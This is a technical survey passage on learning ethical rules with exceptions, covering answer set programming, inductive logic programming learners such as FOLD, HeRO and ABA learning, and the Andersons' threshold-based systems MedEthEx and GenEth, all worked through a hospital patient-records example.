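The first two rules give one answer set for each option. A weak constraint, written `:~`, adds a penalty to every answer set in which its body holds, but does not exclude it. The number before `@` is the penalty, and the number after is the priority level. The solver compares penalties at the highest level first and uses lower levels only to break ties. In an emergency without consent or refusal, sharing has a penalty of 1 at level 1 and withholding has a penalty of 1 at level 2, so the solver selects sharing. If the patient has refused, sharing has a penalty of 1 at level 3, so the solver selects withholding.

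With weak constraints, sharing without consent in an emergency still carries a penalty, even though it is the better option. This is closer to Ross's view of overridden duties than blocking the rule would be. But weak constraints only compare the available options, so the solver always finds a best one, even if every option is terrible, and never derives that an act is wrong.

### Learning from the cases that a rule gets wrong

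Several learners build exceptions in a separate step. They first find a general rule, then collect the cases it wrongly covers and look for a pattern in them.

Dimopoulos and Kakas (1995), in *Learning non-monotonic logic programs*, took this approach with ranked rules. According to Shakerin, Salazar and Gupta (2017), in *A New Algorithm to Automate Inductive Learning of Default Theories*, their method finds patterns in the negative examples and learns rules with explicit negation, whose order determines which one applies. On the hospital's cases, such a learner could start with `wrong :- share.` This rule mislabels cases 2 and 3 as wrong, so the learner would add `-wrong :- consent.` and `-wrong :- emergency.` with higher priority. The second of these mislabels case 4 as not wrong, so the learner would add `wrong :- refused.` with a higher priority still. The result is the ranked version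 above.

Inoue and Kudoh (1997), in *Learning Extended Logic Programs*, presented a system called LELP that uses both kinds of negation. It turns a general rule into a default, identifies exceptions from the negative examples, and generalises them into rules that cancel the default. It can repeat this step to find exceptions to exceptions. For the hospital, the outcome would be:

```
wrong :- share, not ab1.
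ab1 :- consent.
ab1 :- emergency, not ab2.
ab2 :- refused.
```

The name `ab` is short for "abnormal". If the numbers of positive and negative examples are very close, LELP learns parallel defaults with opposite conclusions, or rules that leave either verdict possible. The hospital has two condemned and two excused cases of sharing, so LELP might not treat either verdict as the default. Counting cases is also a doubtful way to choose a moral default, since a hospital's files may contain mostly excusable disclosures because those are the ones people argued about.

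Shakerin and colleagues' own learner, FOLD, chooses conditions by a score called information gain. It starts with a rule that applies to everything and adds the positive condition with the highest gain:

gain = t × (log₂ (p₁ / (p₁ + n₁)) − log₂ (p₀ / (p₀ + n₀)))

Here p₀ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative examples that the rule covers before the change, p₁ and n₁ are the numbers afterwards, and t is the number of positive examples covered both times. When no condition has a positive gain but the rule still covers negative examples, FOLD swaps the positive and negative examples and calls itself to learn the exceptions.

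In their example, Tweety and Et fly, while Polly the penguin and Kitty the cat do not. The condition `bird` has the highest gain, about 0.83, and excludes Kitty. No positive condition excludes Polly without losing the others, so FOLD swaps the examples and learns what is special about Polly:

```
fly(X) :- bird(X), not ab0(X).
ab0(X) :- penguin(X).
```

FOIL, the older algorithm that FOLD extends, learns `fly(X) :- not cat(X), not penguin(X).` This rule fits the four animals but would also classify a stone as able to fly. FOLD avoids this by using only positive conditions until it looks for exceptions. In the 2017 trace, the recursive call receives Polly and no negative examples. *FOLD-R++* (2021) describes a later version in which Tweety and Et become the negative examples, which provides a basis for choosing `penguin` over `bird`.

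FOLD does not always nest exceptions where a person would. Applied by hand to the hospital's five cases, the formula gives these gains in the first step:

| Condition | Condemned cases covered | Acquitted cases covered | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| `share` | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 0.64 |
| `consent` | none | 2 | 0 |
| `emergency` | 4 | 3 | 0.32 |
| `refused` | 4 | none | 1.32 |

FOLD therefore learns `wrong :- refused.` first. Only case 1 is left to explain, so it then learns `wrong :- share, not ab0.`, with consent and emergencies as the two exceptions. This program has an exception predicate, but it gives the same verdicts as the flat version in every situation. Similarly, in a published example where penguins cannot fly but "super penguins" can, FOLD learns a separate rule that super penguins fly, instead of an exception to the penguin exception. It did learn nested exceptions on a mushroom dataset,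 where narrow gills indicate poison unless they are crowded, and that exception does not apply to mushrooms with an enlarging stalk.

When FOLD finds no pattern in an example, it treats the example as noise and lists it by name, as in `fly(X) :- member(X,[jet]).` A designer of ethical rules could use this list to decide which cases to take back to the judge. *Heuristic Based Induction of Answer Set Programs* (2018) also assumes that exceptions share a pattern and noise does not. *Induction of Non-monotonic Logic Programs To Explain Statistical Learning Models* (2019) uses this family of methods to explain the predictions of other machine learning systems.

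Shakerin and colleagues compared FOLD-R, which also handles numbers, with ALEPH, a widely used ILP system. On 125 credit applications, FOLD-R was 81% accurate and ALEPH 53%. Where FOLD-R introduced no exception predicates, the two were almost equally accurate. But FOLD's search is greedy, so unlike ILASP, it cannot guarantee the best program.

### Adding ranked rules one at a time

Defeasible logic makes priorities part of the logic itself. Johnston and Governatori (2003), in *Induction of Defeasible Logic Theories in the Legal Domain*, illustrate it with a small criminal code:

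```
r1:          =>  -guilty
r2: evidence =>  guilty
r3: -motive  ~>  -guilty
r4: alibi    =>  -guilty
r4 > r3 > r2 > r1
```

Rule r1 is the presumption of innocence. Rule r3, marked `~>`, is a defeater, which can block a conclusion but cannot establish one. If there is evidence but no motive, r3 blocks the conclusion that the defendant is guilty. Innocence does not follow either, because r1 is weaker than r2. If the defendant also has an alibi, innocence follows from r4. Defeaters would suit moral considerations that cast doubt on a verdict without supporting the opposite one.

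Johnston and Governatori's learner, HeRO, starts with no rules. In each round it adds the rule, at the position in the ranking, that most increases the number of correctly decided cases. Suppose the hospital's records list only the facts that hold:

| Round | Rule considered | Cases put right | Cases put wrong | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `=> -wrong` | 0, 2, 3 | none | 3 |
| 2 | `refused => wrong` | 4 | none | 4 |
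| 3 | `share => wrong` | 1 | 2, 3 | rejected |

HeRO stops after the second round and misses case 1, the ordinary breach of privacy. It cannot find the five ranked rules that would fit every case, because adding `share => wrong` makes the fit worse until its exceptions are in place. If the records also state when consent and emergencies are absent, HeRO can add `share, -consent, -emergency => wrong` and fit all five cases. This puts the negated conditions back inside a rule, although HeRO's logic was designed to make them unnecessary.

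The greedy search is a compromise because finding a smallest theory is computationally intractable, as Johnston and Governatori show in a companion paper, *An algorithm for the induction of defeasible logic theories from databases*. HeRO still reached 90% accuracy on the 125 credit applications with eight rules and 97% with sixteen. On artificial data about a welfare benefit it reached 99.8%, but missed the requirement that applicants pay contributions in four of the last five years. On a second dataset, designed to test each condition separately, its accuracy fell to 82%. Neural networks had the same problem and scored 77%.

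Other learners build in priorities by ordering or weighting their rules. *Induction of First-Order Decision Lists* describes a learner that puts rules in a fixed order, so specific exceptions, such as irregular English verbs, can come before the general rule. Serrurier and Prade (2007), in *Introducing possibilistic logic in ILP for dealing with exceptions*, use prioritised rules, and Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inductive Learning for Possibilistic Logic Programs Under Stable Models*, learn ASP rules with weights. In Hu and colleagues' medical example, medicine A has a weight of 0.7 both for relieving a pregnant patient's vomiting and for causing malnutrition, while medicine B has weights of 0.6 and 0.1. The program passes these weights on to its conclusions, so a doctor can compare the benefit and risk of each medicine.

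### Exceptions as challenges to assumptions

In assumption-based argumentation (ABA), a rule may rest on an assumption, and every assumption has a contrary. The assumption stands unless an acceptable argument establishes its contrary. De Angelis, Proietti and Toni (2026), in *ABA Learning with Applications to Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give the example of a bank's lending rule:

```
loan(X)   <- employed(X), nobreaks(X)
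breaks(X) <- onleave(X)
```

Here `nobreaks` is an assumption and `breaks` is its contrary. In ASP, the assumption becomes `nobreaks(X) :- not breaks(X).`, which allows exceptions in the same way as the layered version. The argumentative form shows people where they can object. De Angelis, Proietti and Toni (2025) discuss an applicant who is refused a loan because of career breaks and objects that the breaks were parental leave. If the bank agrees, it can add an exception for parental leave to the second rule.

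Proietti and Toni, in *Learning Assumption-based Argumentation Frameworks*, introduced a way to learn such rules by transforming a program step by step. De Angelis, Proietti and Toni (2024), in *Learning Brave Assumption-Based Argumentation Frameworks via ASP*, implemented a version with an ASP solver. On the hospital's cases, here named c0 to c4, it could proceed as follows:

| Step | What it does | Result |
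|---|---|---|
| Rote learning | records the condemned cases as facts | `wrong(c1)`, `wrong(c4)` |
| Folding | replaces the name c1 with a general condition | `wrong(X) <- share(X)`, which also condemns c2 and c3 |
| Assumption introduction | adds an assumption and lists the exceptions | `wrong(X) <- share(X), normal(X)`, with c2 and c3 as abnormal |
| Fact subsumption | deletes a fact that is no longer needed | removes `wrong(c4)` |
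| Folding | generalises the exceptions | `abnormal(X) <- consent(X)` and `abnormal(X) <- emergency(X)`, which also excuses c4 |
| Assumption introduction | limits the second exception | `abnormal(X) <- emergency(X), normal2(X)`, with c4 as the exception |
| Folding | generalises that exception | `abnormal2(X) <- refused(X)` |

This is the layered version with different names. If the learner had instead started with c4 and folded it with `refused`, it would have learned the flat version's clause about refusals. De Angelis and colleagues say that choosing how to fold is the most critical issue in their method.

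The learner's main advantage is that it invents exception predicates as it needs them. It solved all ten problems in a comparison, while ILASP found no solution for three and ran out of time on two. The vocabulary given to ILASP caused the three failures. When the researchers added suitable exception predicates by hand for one of these problems, ILASP solved it in about 37 seconds. The two timeouts are weaker evidence of the learner's advantage, because the researchers used the older ILASP2 algorithm on datasets of about 700 examples. Law and colleagues report that ILASP2 does not scale with the number of examples, a problem that later versions addressed.

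The 2024 method can fit different labels to cases with identical records, a weakness that matters for moral cases. In its worked example, two people are both Quakers and Republicans and nothing in the record distinguishes them, but one is labelled a pacifist and the other is not. The learner still finds a solution because it needs only one acceptable set of arguments in which both labels are correct, although other acceptable sets reverse one of them. If a learner of this kind were given cases 3 and 4 before anyone had recorded the refusal, it could fit both verdicts in the same way, and the hospital might never discover the missing fact.

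*Greedy ABA Learning for Case-Based Reasoning* (De Angelis, Proietti and Toni, 2025) presents a newer variant that removes the arbitrary choices by applying the steps in a fixed way. When cases with the same facts always have the same verdict, this variant matches an existing method that uses the cases themselves as arguments. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025) explains that each case in that method is an exception to the cases it attacks. At the hospital, case 1 would attack case 0, cases 2 and 3 would attack case 1, and case 4 would attack case 3. For a new emergency with no refusal, case 4 is irrelevant, so case 3 defeats case 1 and the employee is acquitted. No one has to write a rule, but a reader has to follow a chain of precedents.

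The latest version, X-ABALearn (De Angelis, Proietti and Toni, 2026), offers a choice of semantics, the standard for deciding whether a set of arguments is acceptable. For ethical rules, this choice affects whether the program can leave a verdict open when arguments conflict.

### Learning which outcome is better

A learner cannot obtain weak constraints from ordinary verdicts. Positive and negative examples state which answer sets should exist, and weak constraints only rank those that do. ILASP therefore accepts ordering examples, which state that one answer set is better than another or that the two are equally good. A judge could compare sharing with withholding in an emergency:

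```
#pos(s, {share}, {}, {emergency.}).
#pos(w, {withhold}, {}, {emergency.}).
#brave_ordering(s, w, <).
```

The last line requires at least one answer set that fits `s` to be better than at least one that fits `w`. A cautious ordering would require every answer set that fits `s` to be better than every one that fits `w`.

Law and colleagues demonstrate the method on a traveller's choice of journeys. From several comparisons, ILASP learned these constraints:

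```
:~ leg_mode(L, walk), leg_crime_rating(L, C), C > 3. [1@3, L, C]
:~ leg_mode(L, bus).                                 [1@2, L]
:~ leg_mode(L, walk), leg_distance(L, D).            [D@1, L, D]
```

The traveller's first priority is to avoid walking through areas with a crime rating above 3, the second is to take few buses, and the last is to walk as short a distance as possible. The extra terms in the brackets make the solver count each leg of the journey separately. Four of the journeys have these costs:

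| Journey | Dangerous walks | Buses | Distance walked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 500 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The traveller preferred A to B and was indifferent between C and D, and the learned constraints reproduce both judgments. D passes through a very dangerous area, but by bus, so its crime rating does not count.

Preferences can have exceptions too. *User Preference Learning*, a page on ILASP's website, explains that ILASP can use contextual facts to learn that avoiding a long walk becomes the first priority when it rains. The page also suggests inferring comparisons from people's choices, assuming that they usually prefer what they choose. This is reasonable for travel, but an employee who shares a record may know that doing so is wrong, so a designer of ethical rules should ask people for moral comparisons directly.

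### Whether anyone could list all the exceptions

All of these methods produce a finite list of exceptions or rankings, and moral particularists doubt that any such list could be right. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, argues in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) that the force of a reason depends on its context. A feature that counts against an act in one situation may be irrelevant in another, or even count in the act's favour. For example, disclosing a patient's allergy to a doctor normally needs justifying, but in an emergency the disclosure is the reason to tell them. Because situations can vary without limit, a rule with another exception added can still fail in some further situation.

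John Horty replies in *Reasons as Defaults* (2012) that reasons can vary in this way even if fixed principles govern them. In Dancy's example, the fact that an object looks red is normally a reason to believe that it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe that the object is blue. Horty represents this with two defaults and gives priority to the one that mentions the drug. The defaults stay the same, while the belief that the appearance supports changes with the circumstances. This is a good answer to the argument that variable reasons rule out principles, but it does not show that a finite set of defaults would cover every case, which is what a learner needs.

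Mark Lance and Margaret Little agree with the particularist that moral generalisations have exceptions nobody can list, but hold that the generalisations still explain things. On their account, a generalisation describes what happens under privileged conditions, and we understand exceptions as departures from those conditions. Lying normally makes an act worse, for example, but not in the board game Diplomacy, where the players have agreed to deceive one another. Someone who understands why the game is different can recognise the same exception in a poker bluff without having it on a list.

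In *AI Ethics & Philosophy of Logic*, Kakas draws on Aristotle to reach a similar position. Kakas argues that ethics cannot be reduced to absolute principles, so moral reasoning has to start from premises that hold "for the most part". He proposes that machines learn defeasible principles, and how to apply them, through continual experience and coaching.

An open exception predicate partly fits this account. The hospital can adopt `wrong :- share, not excused.` without knowing every excuse, and can add new ones at any time. This answers the objection that a principle is useless until someone has stated all its exceptions.

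But only people who edit the program can add excuses to the predicate. The solver treats the excuses it can derive as the only ones, so an employee with a good excuse that nobody has written down gets the verdict `wrong`. Because `excused` only cancels a conclusion, it also cannot reverse the force of a reason. If keeping a record private in an emergency would itself be wrong, the hospital needs another rule for that. The clauses for consent and emergencies share only their head, so the program cannot use them to recognise a third excuse of the same kind.

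The hospital could reduce the harm by adding a defeater that blocks the verdict `wrong` whenever a record contains a fact that appears in no judged case, and sending such cases to a person. This would catch new facts if the vocabulary includes them, but it would miss new combinations of familiar facts, such as a patient who consented and then refused, unless the hospital also checked for combinations that no judge had seen. With that check, most situations would go to a person at first, because the five cases cover only five of the sixteen possible combinations of four yes-or-no facts.

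## Exceptions compared with thresholds on duties

The hospital's rules record an emergency as a yes-or-no fact, so they excuse sharing a file to prevent a rash just as they excuse sharing it to prevent a death. A designer could instead record how much harm the employee would prevent and how serious the breach of confidence would be, and let a learner work out how much prevented harm outweighs a given breach. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson have built several systems on this idea. Their systems also use inductive logic programming, but the learned rules contain numerical bounds where an answer set program would have `not`.

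### Scoring a refusal of treatment

In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) describe MedEthEx, which advises health workers on one type of dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and the worker can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and respect for the patient's autonomy. As in Ross's theory, any of them can give way to another.

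The user scores both actions on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction. For nonmaleficence, for example, −2 means that the action will probably cause severe harm that the worker could have prevented. For autonomy, accepting the refusal gets +2 if the worker believes that the decision is fully autonomous and +1 otherwise, while trying again always gets −1. A decision is fully autonomous if it is well informed and not distorted by outside pressure or by something like pain or irrational fear.

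Subtracting one action's score from the other's gives the duty differential. Suppose a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. Accepting scores (−2, −2, +2) on the three duties and trying again scores (+2, +2, −1), so the differentials in favour of accepting are (−4, −4, 3). MedEthEx learned from this case and three others:

| What the patient refuses, and why | Better action | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
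|---|---|---|---|---|
| a life-saving antibiotic, for religious reasons | accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| a medicine that only eases symptoms, because of false rumours | accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| chemotherapy that would add a few months, because he denies having cancer | try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, because of depression | try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

The numbers are the better action's scores minus the other's. From these cases and their reverses, MedEthEx learned a threshold principle, which prefers one action to another if the differentials reach every lower bound in at least one clause:

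| Clause | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | any | at least 3 |
| 2 | at least −1 | at least −3 | at least −1 |
| 3 | at least 1 | any | at least −2 |
| 4 | any | at least 3 | at least −2 |

In words, the worker should try again if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause some harm or lose a large benefit. The dilemma has 18 cases (three levels of harm, three of lost benefit and two of autonomy), and the principle covers the 14 that MedEthEx was not trained on. The correct answers came from a book by two biomedical ethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the project's ethicist.

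An answer set program gives the same verdicts in all 18 cases without any numbers:

```
accept :- not try_again.
try_again :- harm, not fully_autonomous.
try_again :- large_benefit_lost, not fully_autonomous.
```

The two versions differ when nobody knows why the patient refused. The answer set program recommends trying to persuade the patient again if harm or a large benefit is at stake, because it cannot derive `fully_autonomous`. MedEthEx needs a score for autonomy, so the user has to guess one.

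Numbers are more useful in EthEl, which applies the same principle to reminding elderly patients to take their medicine. An overseer, usually a doctor, enters how much harm a missed dose could do and how many hours it would take for that harm to occur. As time passes, EthEl raises the score for reminding the patient and lowers the score for staying silent, and it issues a reminder when the differentials satisfy the principle. If the patient ignores the reminder, the same calculation determines when to notify the overseer. With only yes-or-no facts, someone would have to set a cut-off time for each drug.

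### How GenEth handles a contradicting case

GenEth (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) extends the method to any dilemma with two possible actions. An ethicist enters cases one at a time, and the system builds up the list of duties and the range of scores as it goes. Each case supplies two examples. The better action's differentials must satisfy the principle, and the same differentials with their signs reversed must not.

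GenEth starts with one clause that has every bound at its lowest possible value, so every case satisfies it. It then raises the bounds until no reversed case satisfies the clause. If this also excludes a case that the principle should cover, GenEth adds another clause for that case.

Their example is a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver avoids an object by moving into a clear lane, and the car should not intervene. Leaving the driver in control is better by 2 on autonomy and equal on everything else, so GenEth learns:

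autonomy ≥ −1

In the second case, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the car should take over. Taking over is better by 2 on lane keeping and worse by 2 on autonomy. The current principle gives the wrong answer, since it prefers leaving the driver in control. GenEth now learns:

(lane keeping ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1) or lane keeping ≥ 1

The new case raised a bound in the old clause and added a second clause. The raised bound works much like an exception, because the car respects the driver's autonomy unless doing so worsens lane keeping too much.

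If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, and both verdicts are correct, changing the bounds cannot separate them, so the ethicist must either add a duty or widen the range of scores. In the example, the case of a driver speeding to hospital led to two new duties, keeping to the speed limit and preventing harm to people. The case of a bale of hay on the road, with another vehicle close behind, required wider ranges for harm and collisions. Identical records with opposite verdicts can also stop ILASP, but a designer who used only yes-or-no facts could not fix this with a finer score.

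After six cases, the principle prefers an action if at least one of these clauses holds:

- lane keeping ≥ 1
- collision prevention ≥ 1
- harm prevention ≥ 1
- speed limit ≥ 1 and harm prevention ≥ −1
- lane keeping, autonomy, speed limit and harm prevention all ≥ −1

Anderson and Anderson want machines to rank their possible actions with such a principle, which they say can define a transitive relation. The relation that these clauses define is not transitive. Take three actions with equal scores for autonomy and speed:

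| Action | Collision prevention | Lane keeping | Harm prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The principle ranks A above B because of collisions and B above A because of lane keeping, so it treats them as equal. It treats B and C as equal for the same reasons. But it ranks C strictly above A, since they differ only in harm. A program that considered C, B and A in that order, and switched whenever the next action was at least as good, would finish with A, the most harmful of the three. An ethicist could repair this principle by judging more cases, but GenEth's learning algorithm would not reveal the problem because it checks the principle only against cases already judged.

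The ranking matters because the approach has been put into practice. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, ran it in both a simulated and a real robot.

### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson evaluated GenEth's principles by asking ethicists the same questions as the system and counting how often their answers matched the system's. They call this an Ethical Turing Test. It had 28 multiple-choice questions about four kinds of dilemma: reminding patients to take medicine, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists took the test, and 123 of their 140 answers (about 88%) matched.

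One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system on every question. The other four agreed with it in 95 of their 112 answers, or about 85%, with individual scores between 75% and 89%. No question had a majority against the system. The most disputed dilemma was the refused treatment, the one MedEthEx was built for. Anderson and Anderson suggest that people are less likely to leave such a sensitive decision to a machine anyway.

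About 60% of the questions were cases that GenEth had learned from. Agreement on those shows that other ethicists share the trainers' verdicts, but only the remaining 40% test whether the principles extend to new cases. In the driving dilemma, two of the eight questions were new. The test also has no fixed pass mark, since a system passes if a "significant number" of its answers match. The result is good evidence that ethicists broadly agree about these dilemmas, but weaker evidence that GenEth generalises well.

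### The same policy with thresholds and with exceptions

The hospital's policy on patient records shows how the two methods respond to the same cases. Suppose an annotator scores withholding and sharing on two duties, confidentiality and harm prevention. The differentials below are the scores for withholding minus those for sharing:

| Case | Confidentiality | Harm prevention | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
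| ordinary request | 2 | 0 | withhold |
| patient consents | 0 | 0 | share |
| emergency | 2 | −3 | share |

One clause fits all three cases. The employee withholds the record if confidentiality is at least 1 and harm prevention is at least −2, and shares it otherwise. The consent case fails the first bound, and the emergency fails the second. The earlier rule with `not consent` and `not emergency` gives the same verdicts.

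(GenEth itself could not accept the consent case with these scores. Reversing (0, 0) gives (0, 0) again, so the same numbers would have to satisfy the principle and fail it. The ethicist would need to find something in favour of sharing, such as its usefulness to the person who asked.)

Next comes a mild emergency with differentials (2, −1), and the judge says to share. The clause says to withhold, so its second bound has to rise above −1. It cannot rise above 0, because the ordinary request must still satisfy it. The clause becomes:

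confidentiality ≥ 1 and harm prevention ≥ 0

This also changes the verdict for an emergency of −2, a case nobody has judged. The change seems right, because if a small harm justifies sharing, a larger one should too.

The rule with exceptions needs no revision here if the annotator records the mild case as an `emergency`. If the judge had said to withhold, the original clause would have fitted the new case without revision, but the rule with exceptions would have had to give opposite verdicts for two emergencies with identical facts. The designer would then have needed a new predicate to tell mild emergencies from severe ones.

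Finally, there is case 4, the emergency in which the patient had refused, where the judge says to withhold. The annotator regards sharing against a refusal as a graver breach and enters (4, −3). The clause fails because harm prevention is below 0, and lowering that bound to −3 would also withhold the record in the first emergency. The principle therefore needs a second clause:

confidentiality ≥ 3

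This works only because the annotator entered a score of 4. If the score were 2, the refusal would be identical to the first emergency, and no set of bounds could separate them.

The number also leaves out the reason for the verdict. An employee who reads "confidentiality at least 3" cannot tell that the clause came from a refusal. If an annotator later scores psychiatric notes 3 because they are especially private, sharing them with a doctor in an emergency will count as wrong, even though the patient never objected. The answer set clause `wrong :- share, refused.` avoids this error because it applies only when the patient has refused.

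### Why a higher score never reverses a preference

Lower bounds have a limit that rules with negation do not. Suppose a threshold principle prefers one action to another, with differentials x₁, …, xₘ. Then at least one clause holds. If its bounds are v₁, …, vₘ, this means that

xᵢ ≥ vᵢ for every duty i.

If some of the differentials rise and none fall, the new values y₁, …, yₘ satisfy yᵢ ≥ xᵢ ≥ vᵢ for every i, so the same clause still holds and the preference remains. Mathematicians call such a principle monotone. Anderson and colleagues describe the inference as common sense when they discuss MedEthEx's first clause.

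A threshold principle can therefore fit a set of judged cases if and only if no case it must reject scores at least as high on every duty as a case it must accept. If such a pair exists, the proof rules out every threshold principle. If not, the learner can give each accepted case its own clause, using that case's differentials as the bounds. So a designer can check before learning starts whether the scores and verdicts are compatible.

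Some ordinary moral judgments fail this check. Suppose that keeping a casual promise scores 1 for fidelity, and a judge says to keep it. A blackmailer then forces someone to make a solemn promise, which scores 2, and the judge says to break it. If the other duties have the same scores in both cases, no threshold principle fits. An answer set program can state the exception directly:

```
keep :- promised, not extorted.
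```

More generally, a program with negation can reproduce any pattern of verdicts on a fixed list of yes-or-no facts. The designer could write one rule for each combination of facts that leads to a given verdict, listing those that hold and putting `not` before the others.

An annotator could make the threshold principle handle an extorted promise correctly by scoring the promise 0 for fidelity, but the annotator would then have applied the exception before the learner saw the case. Consent is handled the same way in the hospital example, where it reduces the confidentiality differential from 2 to 0. In these systems, a person does the non-monotonic reasoning while choosing the scores, so someone who later reads the principle cannot see that reasoning.

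This limit can also be an advantage. A learner that uses `not` freely may pick up an accidental pattern when it has few cases, such as excusing an employee who prevents a small harm but not one who prevents a large harm. A threshold principle cannot do this if the annotator scores the harms in the right order. The limit also helps explain how MedEthEx could cover 18 cases after learning from four. It needed only the antibiotic case to learn a first clause that covers all nine fully autonomous refusals.

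### Writing thresholds in an answer set program

A designer can have both, because answer set rules may contain numerical comparisons. ILASP learned one in Law and colleagues' travel example, where the traveller avoided walking through areas with a crime rating above 3. Any threshold principle can become an answer set program, with one rule for each clause:

```
withhold :- conf(C), C >= 1, harm(H), H >= 0.
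withhold :- conf(C), C >= 3.
```

Here `C` and `H` are the duty differentials. A better version for the hospital uses a number only for harm, which comes in degrees, and gives consent and refusal their own names:

```
wrong :- share, not excused.
excused :- consent.
excused :- prevents(H), H >= 1, not refused.
```

The condition `prevents(H)` means that sharing would prevent harm of degree `H`. This program gives the right verdict in all five cases, including the mild emergency and the refusal, and psychiatric notes no longer cause a problem.

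The comparison `H >= 1` also covers harms more severe than those in the examples, which separate predicates would not. Suppose the designer had used `mild` and `severe`, and the only emergency so far was mild. ILASP would learn `excused :- mild.`, which would not excuse an employee who shared a record to prevent a death. ILASP treats the names as arbitrary symbols, so it cannot infer that a severe harm is a stronger excuse. The designer could add that relation to the background knowledge, but a numeric lower bound makes this unnecessary.

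Learning the bounds enlarges the search, because every possible bound adds a candidate condition. With three duties and nine possible differentials for each, from −4 to 4, there are 729 combinations of bounds for a single clause. ILASP's bias towards short programs also does not help it choose a bound. If the only emergency had a harm level of 3, `H >= 1` and `H >= 3` would both fit and be equally long. GenEth would favour the more general bound, but if the exact bound matters, the designer should collect cases close to it.

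The ethics studies that used XHAIL and ILED did not include this combination, and their learned rules contain no numerical comparisons. Answer set programming itself does not prevent the combination.

### Can anyone score a duty from −2 to 2?

Dyoub and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure the importance of ethical duties on a scale from 2 to −2. They also say that the Andersons' systems compute a weighted sum for each action and choose the action with the highest sum. That is true of W.D., an early system named after Ross, as their own survey of the field says, but not of MedEthEx or GenEth.

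Anderson and Anderson rejected weighted sums because fixed weights cannot capture how the duties interact. MedEthEx's four cases are enough to show this. Let n, b and a be the weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. The better action must have the higher total in every case, so:

1. From the antibiotic case, 3a > 4n + 4b.
2. From the symptom-relief case, a > b.
3. From the chemotherapy case, n + b > a.
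4. From the surgery case, 2b > a.

The first and third give 3a > 4(n + b) > 4a, so a must be negative. The second and fourth give 2a > 2b > a, so a must be positive. a can't be both, so no weights fit all four cases, although MedEthEx's four clauses fit them all.

The scores measure how far an action satisfies or violates a duty, not how important the duty is. The learned bounds determine which duty prevails. People must still be able to score actions reliably, which seems feasible for MedEthEx, since most health workers can distinguish some harm from severe harm. A threshold principle also requires less of the scores than a weighted sum does, because it never converts units of harm into units of autonomy.

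Using the difference between two actions' scores assumes that steps on the same scale are equal. Causing severe harm instead of doing nothing is a difference of 2, and so is doing nothing instead of preventing severe harm. Many people think the first choice is much worse. In an answer set program, a designer who agrees could put bounds on each action's score instead of on the difference.

The range need not stop at 2 either. Anderson and Anderson (2015) say in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* that the approach leaves the features, degrees and duties open for each domain. But this flexibility strengthens a different version of the objection, that an annotator who knows the verdict can choose scores that fit it. The hospital's annotator may have done this by giving the refusal a 4. The hospital could reduce the risk by having one person score the actions and another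 judge the cases. Neither the 2006 nor the 2014 paper reports whether independent annotators would give the same scores.

Yes-or-no predicates have the same problem, because somebody still has to decide how much danger counts as an `emergency`. With only two levels, annotators disagree less often, but each disagreement is larger.

### Relying on ethicists' verdicts

Hooker and Kim criticised the Andersons' approach more broadly in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, presented at the 2018 conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). They argue that moral intuitions are not arguments and that irrelevant details of a situation can sway them. They also argue that professional ethicists are no more reliable than other people, though they acknowledge that the research they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and does not directly test their intuitions. Finally, they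 object that the method does not help when ethicists disagree.

Anderson and Anderson say in both the 2014 and 2015 papers that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists have no consensus. GenEth can at least show whether ethicists disagree about which features matter, how strongly each is present or how much weight each has. Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may have to act anyway, and that doing nothing is also a choice. Their point is fair for a car on the road, but less so for an advisory system like MedEthEx, which can leave the decision to its user.

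*GenEth*, the journal version published that November (Anderson and Anderson, 2018), still relies on a consensus of ethicists. In an interview published as *Towards Moral Machines*, Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) repeat that no duty is absolute and that principles should come from agreed cases. Michael Anderson adds that if two duties are nearly tied when time runs out, the machine can choose either. That would let a machine act in a close case, but it does not answer Hooker and Kim, because two groups of ethicists can be certain of opposite verdicts.

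Hooker and Kim's other main objection concerns autonomy. They imagine a company that gives false testimony to send a manager to prison, to the benefit of ten thousand other people. They say the Andersons' system would have to score the violation of the manager's autonomy at −10,001 to prevent this, but that −2 would be enough if only one person benefited. This would follow if the system added up the scores, but with lower bounds, a clause can protect autonomy regardless of how much good the alternative would do, as MedEthEx's first clause does. The company's system would still need to learn such a clause from suitable cases, and MedEthEx's cases involved only one patient at a time.

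Their medication example is more damaging. A patient refuses a dose that would only make her more comfortable, and the system has to decide whether to notify an overseer. The Andersons say it should not, because notifying would violate her autonomy. Hooker and Kim disagree that it would violate her autonomy, since notifying need not stop her from doing anything she plans to do. In their account of the example, the scores for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy are (0, 1, −2) for notifying and (0, −1, 2) for staying silent. With these scores, silence is preferable under MedEthEx's principle. If both autonomy scores are 0 instead, the principle's second clause holds in both directions and the two actions tie. A different understanding of one duty therefore changes the answer, even though the principle stays the same.

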